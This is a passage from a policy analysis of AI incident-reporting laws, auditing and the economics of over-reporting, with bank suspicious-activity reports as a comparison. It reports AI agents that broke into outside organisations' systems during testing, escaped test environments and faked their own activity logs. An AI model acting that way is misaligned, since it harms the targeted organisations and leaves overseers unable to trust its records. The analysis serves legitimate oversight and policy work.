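The order of events also supports this worry. OpenAI disclosed its incident after the victim had gone public, and Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. In July, KQED listed Meta among the developers that had revealed no such events and warned that their silence did not prove there had been none. Within weeks, Meta disclosed one. Still, Anthropic looked for its three cases and published them although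 no law required it to, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear for their reputation will always keep companies quiet.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such events systematically and let outsiders lead or review inquiries into the worst ones.

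California has published no count of the incident reports it has received. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had arrived through the state's portal, he gave no number, but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold. He had already told legislators that the state knew of the summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosure. The first official figures are due from January 2027. A total of zero could mean either that nothing reportable had happened or that the companies had read the definition narrowly.

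### Calls to change the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but saw more work to do. By September he was stressing what California had lost when the governor vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and he told Mission Local he believed that bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 defined a safety incident by whether it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so an event could qualify before anyone was hurt. His claim is plausible but untestable, since a company could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

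OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law that replaced it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also sought stronger security throughout a model's development. The proposed monitoring might have caught the attack sooner, but the state would learn what it found only if legislators also widened the duty to report.

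Late amendments narrowed the duty to report incidents before SB 53 passed. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists these amendments, which limited some incident categories to events that cause harm. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and moved companies' assessments of risk from internal use out of public view. New York narrowed its bill too. The bill originally covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for its author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The final act adopted California's four categories instead.

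The Carnegie report to which Ziosi contributed supports SB 53's general approach, but it says California still has work to do, including making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential.

### A European definition built for products

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition requires far less damage than California's, but it fits general-purpose models awkwardly.

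Under the Act, an AI system is something people use, such as software that reads X-rays. If it misses a tumour, there is a specific patient, hospital and product to examine. A model is a component that other companies build into thousands of products, so its developer may never hear about the patient, or may be unable to tell whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. The events a developer sees first, such as a model that escapes its test environment, may not have harmed anyone yet.

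The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, so the duty to report could depend on which model did what. The Code of Practice closes part of the gap by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But a company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025.

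### Employees as a second source

If a company doesn't report a problem, an employee might. But SB 53's own ban on retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A product engineer who comes across falsified logs may not qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) criticised late amendments, including one that removed contractors, for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

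LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. In Anthropic's three cases, an outside evaluator ran the test, so the evaluator's staff might have been the first to notice a problem. LawAI also objects that the danger must meet the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, and SB 53 leaves that protection intact. Business groups opposed to the bill argued that this law already covered AI workers, but it leaves a gap for conduct that is dangerous but legal. If SB 53 does not require a company to report an incident, the company's failure to report it is not a violation that an employee could disclose.

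### A hiring law that few employers visibly followed

New York City has a disclosure law that leaves companies to decide whether it applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses this software must have it tested every year for race and sex bias by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants.

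In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports posted by 18 employers (under 5%) and notices posted by 13.

The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. A company whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can decide that its tool falls outside the law. Nobody outside the company can see how much the score counted, so an employer that ignored the law looks the same as one that had no duty under it. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

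In nearly all the audits that employers did post, the bias measure was above 0.8, meaning that the tool selected every group at more than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group. US employment cases often use that figure as a rule of thumb. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover them.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it examined, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department.

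SB 53's incident rule has the same weakness. A developer that decides an event does not qualify as a reportable incident need not tell the state or explain why. At a bank, an analyst who closes an alert normally writes down the reason, and an examiner can later read the file. However, California could question every large AI developer individually, which no New York City agency could do with every employer.

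### Whether a wider duty would bring a flood

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Emergency officials have other work, and running the existing scheme could cost the office low millions of dollars a year, according to a legislative estimate. A broad reporting duty could bury a dangerous incident among hundreds of trivial ones, as critics say has happened with SARs.

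The number of reports a wider rule would produce depends heavily on its wording. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test logs and found three break-ins, so it would have filed only a few reports under a rule that covered every case in which a model enters an outside organisation's computers without permission. A rule that covered any attempt to get around a restriction during testing could produce a great many reports, since models try such things far more often than they succeed. Legislators could cover the events of 2026 without adopting this second rule.

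A scandal could still push companies from under-reporting to over-reporting. After the break-ins, California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Office of Emergency Services briefed developers on their duties. If a hidden incident later killed someone, legislators might raise the fines and extend the duty to anything that "could" compromise another organisation, the word OpenAI used in its own proposal. A company's lawyers would then have good reason to report doubtful cases, especially as the reports are confidential. But while banks report on their customers, an AI company would be reporting a fault in its own product. That gives it a reason for restraint that banks lack and makes a sudden flood of reports less likely.

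## The view that written duties work once someone checks them

Some scholars and officials defend paperwork while accepting much of the criticism of it. In their view, inspectors can't check a company's safety work until the company has written it down. They expect written duties to fail when nobody follows up on them, as happened with New York City's hiring law.

### Inspecting plans when results are hard to measure

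The theory behind this view comes from research on factories and food plants. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied rules in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection that make firms plan for a public goal but let them choose the means. They contrasted this approach with two older ones, technology-based and performance-based regulation. For a plant that smokes salmon, technology-based regulation would specify which oven to use, while performance-based regulation would limit the bacteria in the finished fish and let the plant decide how to meet that limit. Management-based regulation would require the plant to work out where contamination could occur, set a limit at each of those points (such as a minimum oven temperature), keep records, and decide in advance what staff will do when a reading falls short.

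The state can require a particular oven if plants are alike enough for one to suit them all, or set a limit on bacteria if inspectors can measure bacteria cheaply. When plants differ and results are hard to measure, it can't rely on either rule, and it makes more sense to have each firm write a plan and then to inspect the plan. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call the government a "meta-regulator" in this arrangement because it directs firms to regulate themselves but keeps the power to oversee how well they do it.

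AI clearly meets the condition about results, since the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses are too rare to count. Whether AI companies differ enough is less clear, because only a handful build the most capable models, and they use similar methods. A better argument for flexibility is that those methods change quickly, so a test written into a statute could be useless a year later. But flexibility doesn't require companies to write the rules, because a state agency could update a common standard every few months.

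### Where the theory expects failure

Coglianese and Lazer concluded that management-based regulation ties government and business together in a far more complex way than most regulation does. Regulators need to step in at several stages of production, and people disagree about what "good management" is.

At the salmon plant, an inspector who reads only the plan can't tell whether staff follow it. If she also reads the temperature log, she still has to trust whoever filled it in, so at some point she needs to put her own thermometer in the oven. Even then, the fish could be unsafe if the plan set the temperature too low, so she also has to know enough about fish to challenge the plan.

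The more a firm's interests differ from the public's, the less a duty to plan will achieve without inspection. A salmon plant that makes its customers ill soon loses them, so it has some reason to plan well even without an inspector. An AI company has less reason, because it would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe but would lose money immediately by delaying a release.

Coglianese and Nash, who favor the approach, found in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that it can yield positive results, but thought these unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make it society's main means of environmental protection. Their warning applies directly to California's law on frontier AI, which consists largely of duties to plan and disclose.

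### The Carnegie case for "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the principle of "trust but verify" a few months before SB 53 passed. Shortly after the governor signed the bill, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published a Carnegie Endowment guide for the officials who now have to make these measures work.

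Its argument starts from a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Suppose that three developers, in their summaries of risks from internal use, each tell the state that a model disabled its own monitoring. One such summary could reflect a single company's mistake, but three would suggest a wider problem, and legislators could respond with a specific rule about monitoring.

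The state will also get information from sources other than AI developers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services must give members of the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A hacked company could then report the attack itself, and officials could compare its account with the developer's.

The Carnegie report lists several early choices that will shape California's approach for years. One is how detailed the frameworks should be. An inspector can do little with a promise to "test for hacking ability before release". If the framework commits the company to 50 attempts on each of 20 practice networks, and to withholding a model that takes over more than three, someone else can repeat the test and compare the results. But such a precise promise goes out of date quickly, and SB 53's fines already give companies a reason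 to stay vague. A framework could avoid some of these problems by letting the tests change while fixing who approves a release and what evidence they must see first.

Another choice is how to sort incidents by urgency. The theft of a model's weights may call for a response within hours, while a model that deceived its developer during a test might need weeks of technical study. The Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes, needs staff who can tell these cases apart.

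Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organizations it concerns. Michael Chen, one of its writers, joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another writer, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was in the advisory group, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and lists the work as completed beforehand, so the moves alone are not a reason to dismiss its argument. They also show how few people have this expertise. If California recruits its inspectors from the same small group as the companies, some inspectors may hope to work for a company they inspect.

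### The missing means of checking

SB 53 requires no external audit, and the Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organizations able to test AI models and judge companies' claims. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make the technology advance much faster than officials can study it.

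The evidence may also be gone by the time officials investigate. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish, but an investigator would mainly need the model's activity logs. If a developer reported an incident on day 15 and deleted the logs on day 30, officials would have little to examine besides the developer's short description. Banks, by contrast, must keep the records behind each SAR for five years.

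### What California and the White House are adding

After the break-ins of summer 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. It convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to explore how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. Newsom also ordered agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

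The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

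The baseline standards are still only proposals, but they would be the biggest change from SB 53, which sets no minimum for a framework's content. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, as saying that AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". The article also quotes praise from several safety advocates, but it draws on the governor's press releases, whose writers had no reason to include critics.

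The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
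- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It also had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in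 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards the auditor would apply.

| | Illinois law | California's November proposals | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The developer, in its framework | The state sets a baseline | The companies |
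| What outsiders check | Internal controls and compliance with the framework | Models, during training, development and deployment | Whether internal controls work |
| When checks begin | Audit duty starts January 2028 | Unknown; not yet law | Companies hire auditors by December 31, 2026 |
| What the state can do | Fine a developer that breaks the law | Order a shutdown in an emergency | Nothing under the Accord |

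### Whether AI can make compliance cheap

All this checking costs money. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate of $61 billion for financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada. They argue that AI will make many compliance tasks much cheaper. It could test other models, watch for security incidents, and compile and file transparency reports. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation.

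Automation would not remove every burden of compliance. An AI agent can't guard a data center's doors, and some safety tests need people to try to break the model. Automation also can't shorten a required waiting period, such as a rule that a company hold back a model's weights for six months.

For laws passed before the compliance tools are ready, O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps the law from taking effect until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against exporting models that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test for such models exists. The test would have to cost at most $10,000 per model, be available to every company on fair terms, and produce a summary that a person can easily review. Its false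 positive and false negative rates would each have to be 1 percent or lower.

At those error rates, if 1,000 models took the test and five were dangerous, it would probably catch all five but also flag about ten of the 995 harmless ones. Experts would still have to examine about 15 models by hand, but that is far easier than examining 1,000.

The trigger's main weakness, which the authors acknowledge, is that dangerous abilities may arrive before the tool that detects them, leaving the law inactive when the public most needs it. They also suggest that companies using an approved tool could face fewer inspections, or that a court could presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A company would lose this protection if it gave the tool misleading information or manipulated it. Regulators would need a way to detect this, and the false information may come from the AI itself. During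 the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, so a company that relied on similar agents for its compliance records would need a separate record that the agents couldn't alter.

Cheaper compliance would weaken the argument that safety rules burden small companies, but it could also encourage companies to file reports that nobody needs. It would do little to help the inspector unless the state also automated some of its own work, as O'Keefe and Frazier recommend.

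### When the company picks its own auditor

The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects independent AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, investigating and verifying companies' safety protocols and legal compliance (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). But accounting firms can have conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, while Enron was paying it for both auditing and consulting.

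Illinois forbids some of the worst arrangements, such as fees that depend on the result. But an auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years still has $10 million at stake. With only a few large AI developers to audit, it couldn't easily replace a client it had offended. The Accord leaves companies to hire their own auditors. A client can also limit what the auditor may examine, as OpenAI did with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

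This is a serious objection to verification as governments now plan it, but it applies more to some checks than to others. Power objects to audits because auditors can rarely repeat the work itself. With AI they often can, since an auditor with access to the model can rerun a hacking test and compare the score with the published one, and a second auditor can check the first. An auditor who wants to keep the client has the most room to be generous about the danger threshold, which remains a matter of judgment. The state could reduce that temptation by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on all developers, though the auditor's staff might still hope for jobs at the companies they audit.

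## Do penalties for missed reports produce useless ones?

Banks risk heavy fines for failing to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) but none for filing a needless one, and the new AI laws are one-sided in the same way. An economic model predicts when such penalties will make reports useless. Researchers have compared its predictions with what banks did in the United States, Italy and the Netherlands.

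### A model of crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts set out the model in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). It has two players, a bank and the government, and a single money transfer that may be laundering. The bank wants to maximise its profit, while the government wants to catch launderers without wasting its own money or the bank's. Their interests differ because the bank pays for monitoring and reporting but gains nothing when a launderer goes to prison.

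Events happen in this order:

1. Chance decides whether the transfer is laundering or legal.
2. The bank decides whether to monitor the transfer, which costs money. If it does, it receives a signal, either high (probably laundering) or low (probably legal). The signal is sometimes wrong.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A bank that hasn't monitored can't report, because it lacks the details the form asks for.
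4. The government sees only whether there is a report. It then chooses how hard to investigate, and greater effort gives it a better chance of learning the truth.
5. If the government finds laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

Takáts relied on five assumptions. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows. The government fines the bank only for failing to report laundering. The bank is never certain whether a transfer is laundering. It must both monitor transfers and report suspicious ones. Finally, nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided not to report a transfer, so a court can't tell whether that decision was reasonable.

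Under these assumptions, a higher fine isn't always better. The bank in this model is an honest informant that is unsure of its facts, and a severe penalty makes it report transfers that it believes are legal. Economists often argue for severe penalties because they deter criminals, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an honest bank.

### Why a fine can be too small or too large

A useful fine has to be large enough that the bank prefers monitoring to ignoring its customers, and small enough that the bank stays silent when the signal is low. Takáts calls the lower bound F* and the upper bound F**:

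F* = (p × c + m) / (α × δ × I₀)

F** = c / (β × I₀)

Here c is the cost of a report, and m is the cost of monitoring. The share of transfers that are laundering is α, the accuracy of the signal is δ, and the share of transfers that produce a high signal is p. The chance that a low-signal transfer is laundering is β, and the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transfer is I₀.

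Suppose that 10 percent of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. Among 1,000 transfers, 100 are laundering, and 90 of those give a high signal. So do 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only high signals, it files 180 reports, half of which involve laundering. The other 820 transfers include ten cases of laundering, or one in 82.

Now suppose that prosecuting a launderer is worth 100 to society, and that investigating a transfer with a success rate of I costs the government 50 × I². The government then does best when its success rate equals the chance that the transfer is laundering. It therefore investigates reported transfers with a success rate of 50 percent and unreported ones with a rate of one in 82. It prosecutes 45 of the 90 launderers whom the bank reported and almost none of the other ten, so it catches about 45 percent of all laundering.

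A report costs the bank 1, and monitoring costs it 0.5. When the signal is low, a bank that doesn't report pays a fine only if the transfer is laundering (one chance in 82) and the government finds out (also one in 82), a combined chance of one in 6,724. Not reporting is therefore cheaper as long as the fine is below 6,724, which is F**.

The lower bound is the smallest fine that makes monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Monitoring every transfer and reporting the high signals costs the bank 0.68 per transfer on average. It also removes the risk of a fine on transfers that are laundering and give a high signal, which make up 9 percent of all transfers. The government would have uncovered one in 82 of these, so monitoring cuts the chance of a fine by about 0.11 percentage points per transfer. That reduction is worth 0.68 only if the fine is at least about 620.

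| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Reports that are right | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 76 | Doesn't monitor | 0 | None filed | 10% |
| About 76 to 620 | No stable outcome | – | – | – |
| About 620 to 6,724 | Monitors and reports high signals | 180 | 50% | 45% |
| Above 6,724 | Monitors and reports everything | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

When the fine is between 76 and 620, each side's best choice gives the other a reason to change its own. If the bank doesn't monitor, the government investigates every transfer with a 10 percent success rate, and the bank then finds it cheaper to monitor. But once the bank monitors, the government almost stops checking unreported transfers, so the bank no longer fears the fine.

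When the fine exceeds 6,724, the bank reports every transfer, so the government learns nothing from the reports. It prosecutes the same 10 percent of launderers as it would if the bank filed none, and the 1.5 the bank spends per transfer is wasted. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "Information Laffer curve", after the idea that tax revenue falls once tax rates become too high. The fall is abrupt here because the signal has only two values. A real bank with finer degrees of suspicion would lower its standard for reporting gradually as fines rose.

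The model also implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful. If a prosecution were worth 150 instead of 100, the government would investigate harder, and a bank that failed to report would be more likely to get caught. The range of fines that produce useful reports would drop to between about 413 and 4,483, so a fine of 5,000 that had worked well would now make the bank report everything. But legislators tend to raise fines after a disaster.

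### What happens when reports become cheap

The cost of writing a report discourages the bank from filing needless ones. If a report costs only 0.05 and everything else in the example stays the same, the bank needs a fine of at least about 464 before it will monitor. But any fine above 336 makes it report everything. A fine of any size therefore fails to produce useful reports, and the government does best to abolish it and go without reports.

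In this example, a fine can be useful only if a report costs at least about 0.07, or one-seventh of the cost of monitoring. Takáts warned in 2006 that technology was likely to make reporting cheaper and could set off the problem. At the time, FinCEN estimated that a compliance officer needed half an hour to three hours to complete a SAR. AI can draft the narrative much faster, and O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to automate AI companies' reports too.

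AI would also make monitoring cheaper. If the costs of monitoring and reporting both fell to a twentieth of their original level, there would again be a range of useful fines, from about 31 to 336. But a regulator who kept the old fine of 1,000 would still get a flood of reports. Better detection would help more. If AI raised the signal's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent, a fine between about 4,600 and 39,800 would work even if each report cost 0.05 and monitoring cost as much as before. The danger comes mainly from AI that writes reports without improving the judgment behind them.

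Takáts proposes charging banks for each report. A fee of 0.95 would raise the cost of a report from 0.05 back to 1 and restore the original range. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so the industry would pay nothing overall but each bank would still have a reason to hesitate before reporting. The fee would be hard to defend in public, because a bank that failed to report a terrorist could blame it.

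### The American trends

Takáts compared the model with US figures on fines, reports and prosecutions. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Between 1997 and 2000, banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed about 20,000 more SARs each year than the year before. From 2001 to 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the Patriot Act, the yearly increase was about 45,000. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined.

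FinCEN itself complained of defensive filing in 2005. It feared banks were coming to believe that the way to avoid scrutiny was to file more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

These trends fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutions began to fall three years before the first of the FinCEN fines in Takáts's figures, although other penalties were already rising. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they miss drug traffickers caught with the help of a SAR. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after 2001. Takáts had no comparison group of similar banks with lower fines, and he had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant.

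### What inspections did in Italy

A better test would compare banks that came under pressure with similar banks that didn't. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) does this for 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, when supervisors inspected 325 of them. It measures how the number of suspicious transaction reports, the Italian equivalent of SARs, changed after a bank's inspection, and compares that change with the change at uninspected banks of similar size, location and reporting history.

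Inspections led banks to file about 18 percent more reports. If the banks had been reporting indiscriminately to avoid penalties, most of the extra reports would have been poor. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates each one from 0 to 5 for risk. High-rated reports rose by about 1.7 per bank per quarter and low-rated ones by about 1.6, so the share of high-rated reports didn't change significantly.

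Banks also grade each report when they file it. After an inspection, they graded a larger share as high-risk, although the intelligence unit saw no such improvement. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have sincerely believed their reports were better, or may have wanted to look diligent.

Inspections alone made little difference. The increase came from banks that supervisors then acted against, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine. There were too few cases to separate the effect of fines from that of letters, so the study tests enforcement in general, not the large fines in Takáts's model.

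The supervisors also chose which banks to inspect, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. All four researchers worked for the Bank of Italy, which carried out many of the inspections. A more important limit is that most of these banks filed few reports. The typical bank filed two per quarter, while the ten largest filers in the United States average more than 200,000 a year each. In the model's terms, many of the Italian banks were probably below F*, where more pressure brings better monitoring. The study doesn't show what more pressure would do to a bank that already files defensively.

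*Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a second Italian study, reached a gloomier conclusion. It examined 2009 to 2012, after Italy stopped giving banks fixed criteria for reporting and asked them to judge the risk themselves. In its model, a bank reports a transfer when the evidence of laundering exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed launderers but more false alarms.

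They found that banks had lowered their threshold for reporting, and that Italian bankers were "likely to 'cry wolf'". The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5 percent of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008 and 20.7 percent in 2009. The share then fell to 4 percent in 2011. The researchers attribute this fall to a new computer system at the unit and not to better reports from the banks.

The evidence for a lower bar for reporting is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers couldn't observe the bar, so they estimated it from the number of reports relative to recorded crime. A rise in reports therefore counts almost automatically as a lower bar, even if banks had become better at noticing laundering. In the main regression, the estimated bar and the rate of recorded laundering rise together, but the researchers describe them as moving in opposite directions. Dalla Pellegrina and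 colleagues also conclude that banks missed fewer launderers, but they inferred this from their model because they had no data on missed cases.

The two studies can both be right. A vague new rule may have led banks across the country to report more doubtful cases, while inspectors later pushed individual lax banks to look properly for suspicious activity. The dismissal rates also show that the harm from false alarms depends partly on the office that receives them. Better software let the Italian unit work through a backlog that had left 37 percent of the 2011 reports unanalysed.

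### Why Dutch reports became fewer and better

In the Netherlands, banks gained similar discretion and then reported less. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) compares the country with the United States. Dutch businesses other than money-transfer firms such as Western Union filed 50,631 reports of unusual transactions in 2005 and 25,093 in 2007. Convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48 percent of the banks' 2007 reports to be suspicious.

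Low fines are part of their explanation. The maximum Dutch penalty for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250. In the same period, US authorities fined AmSouth Bank $50 million and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO $80 million. Dutch officials also wrote the reporting criteria with the industry's trade associations, and their inspectors preferred advice to punishment. Dutch banks therefore risked little by leaving out a doubtful case.

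The intelligence unit also knew more than the banks did, because it could combine their reports with police files, tax records, social security data and the company register. A jeweller might find an expensive purchase merely unusual, but the unit could see that the buyer's declared income was too low to explain it. Combining the records made weak reports useful, though it also reduced people's privacy.

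The Dutch case supports Takáts's advice to lower fines, but it can't show how much the fines mattered. In 2005, the government also raised the amount above which banks had to report certain transactions from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut the number of reports whatever the penalty. Money laundering had been a separate offence in the Netherlands only since 2001, so convictions may have risen because prosecutors were learning to use the new law. If money-transfer firms are included, the total number of reports grew, partly because two large firms had just become subject to the reporting duty.

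Unger and van Waarden doubt that the United States could copy the Dutch approach. American companies face heavy penalties, frequent lawsuits and unpredictable courts in many areas of law, so they learn to protect themselves with paperwork. Lower fines for one kind of report might not change that habit. This also matters for AI, because a developer in California has to worry about private lawsuits as well as SB 53's modest maximum fine.

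### TD Bank's missing reports

Banks can file defensively and still fail to report important activity. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3.1 billion to four US authorities over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024). US institutions had filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year that ended ten days earlier.

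TD Bank did not monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, by the security professionals' association ASIS International, puts this at 92 percent of the bank's total transactions. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report on time and accurately. The bank also filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) late.

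One customer, which claimed to be a travel agency, moved so much cash that the bank filed nearly 2,000 currency transaction reports on it, covering more than $85 million. Those reports require no judgment. But the bank never filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on this cash, although a travel agency has little reason to handle so much. The staff responsible for the account were tracking how much revenue it brought in.

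Another customer, Da Ying Sze, laundered drug money through accounts in other people's names. Branch employees repeatedly reported his deposits to the bank's compliance department, whose staff told them to stop sending such reports for periods of up to six months. The bank did file SARs on more than $300 million of transactions by Sze and his network, but filed many of them late. Most of the SARs didn't name him as a subject, and the six that did covered less than a tenth of his activity. A police officer counting the SARs would therefore have overestimated how much the bank was cooperating.

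The cause was mostly underfunding. Managers held compliance spending nearly flat while the bank grew, and in their self-assessments they listed this "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment. By 2018, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review. When a senior executive raised concerns about resources, the head of anti-money-laundering proposed looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

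TD Bank behaved like a bank in Takáts's model whose fine is too low to make monitoring worthwhile, although US penalties are among the highest in the world. Managers react to the penalty they expect, which depends on how likely they think they are to be caught. FinCEN fined the bank in 2013 for failing to report a Ponzi scheme, and the failures went on for another decade. A cautious bank that faces the same written penalty but expects an examiner to reopen its files may report almost everything. Raising the fine for all banks would therefore reduce underreporting but increase overreporting, while lowering it would do the opposite. Inspections aimed at the banks that report too little, as in Italy, can avoid this tradeoff.

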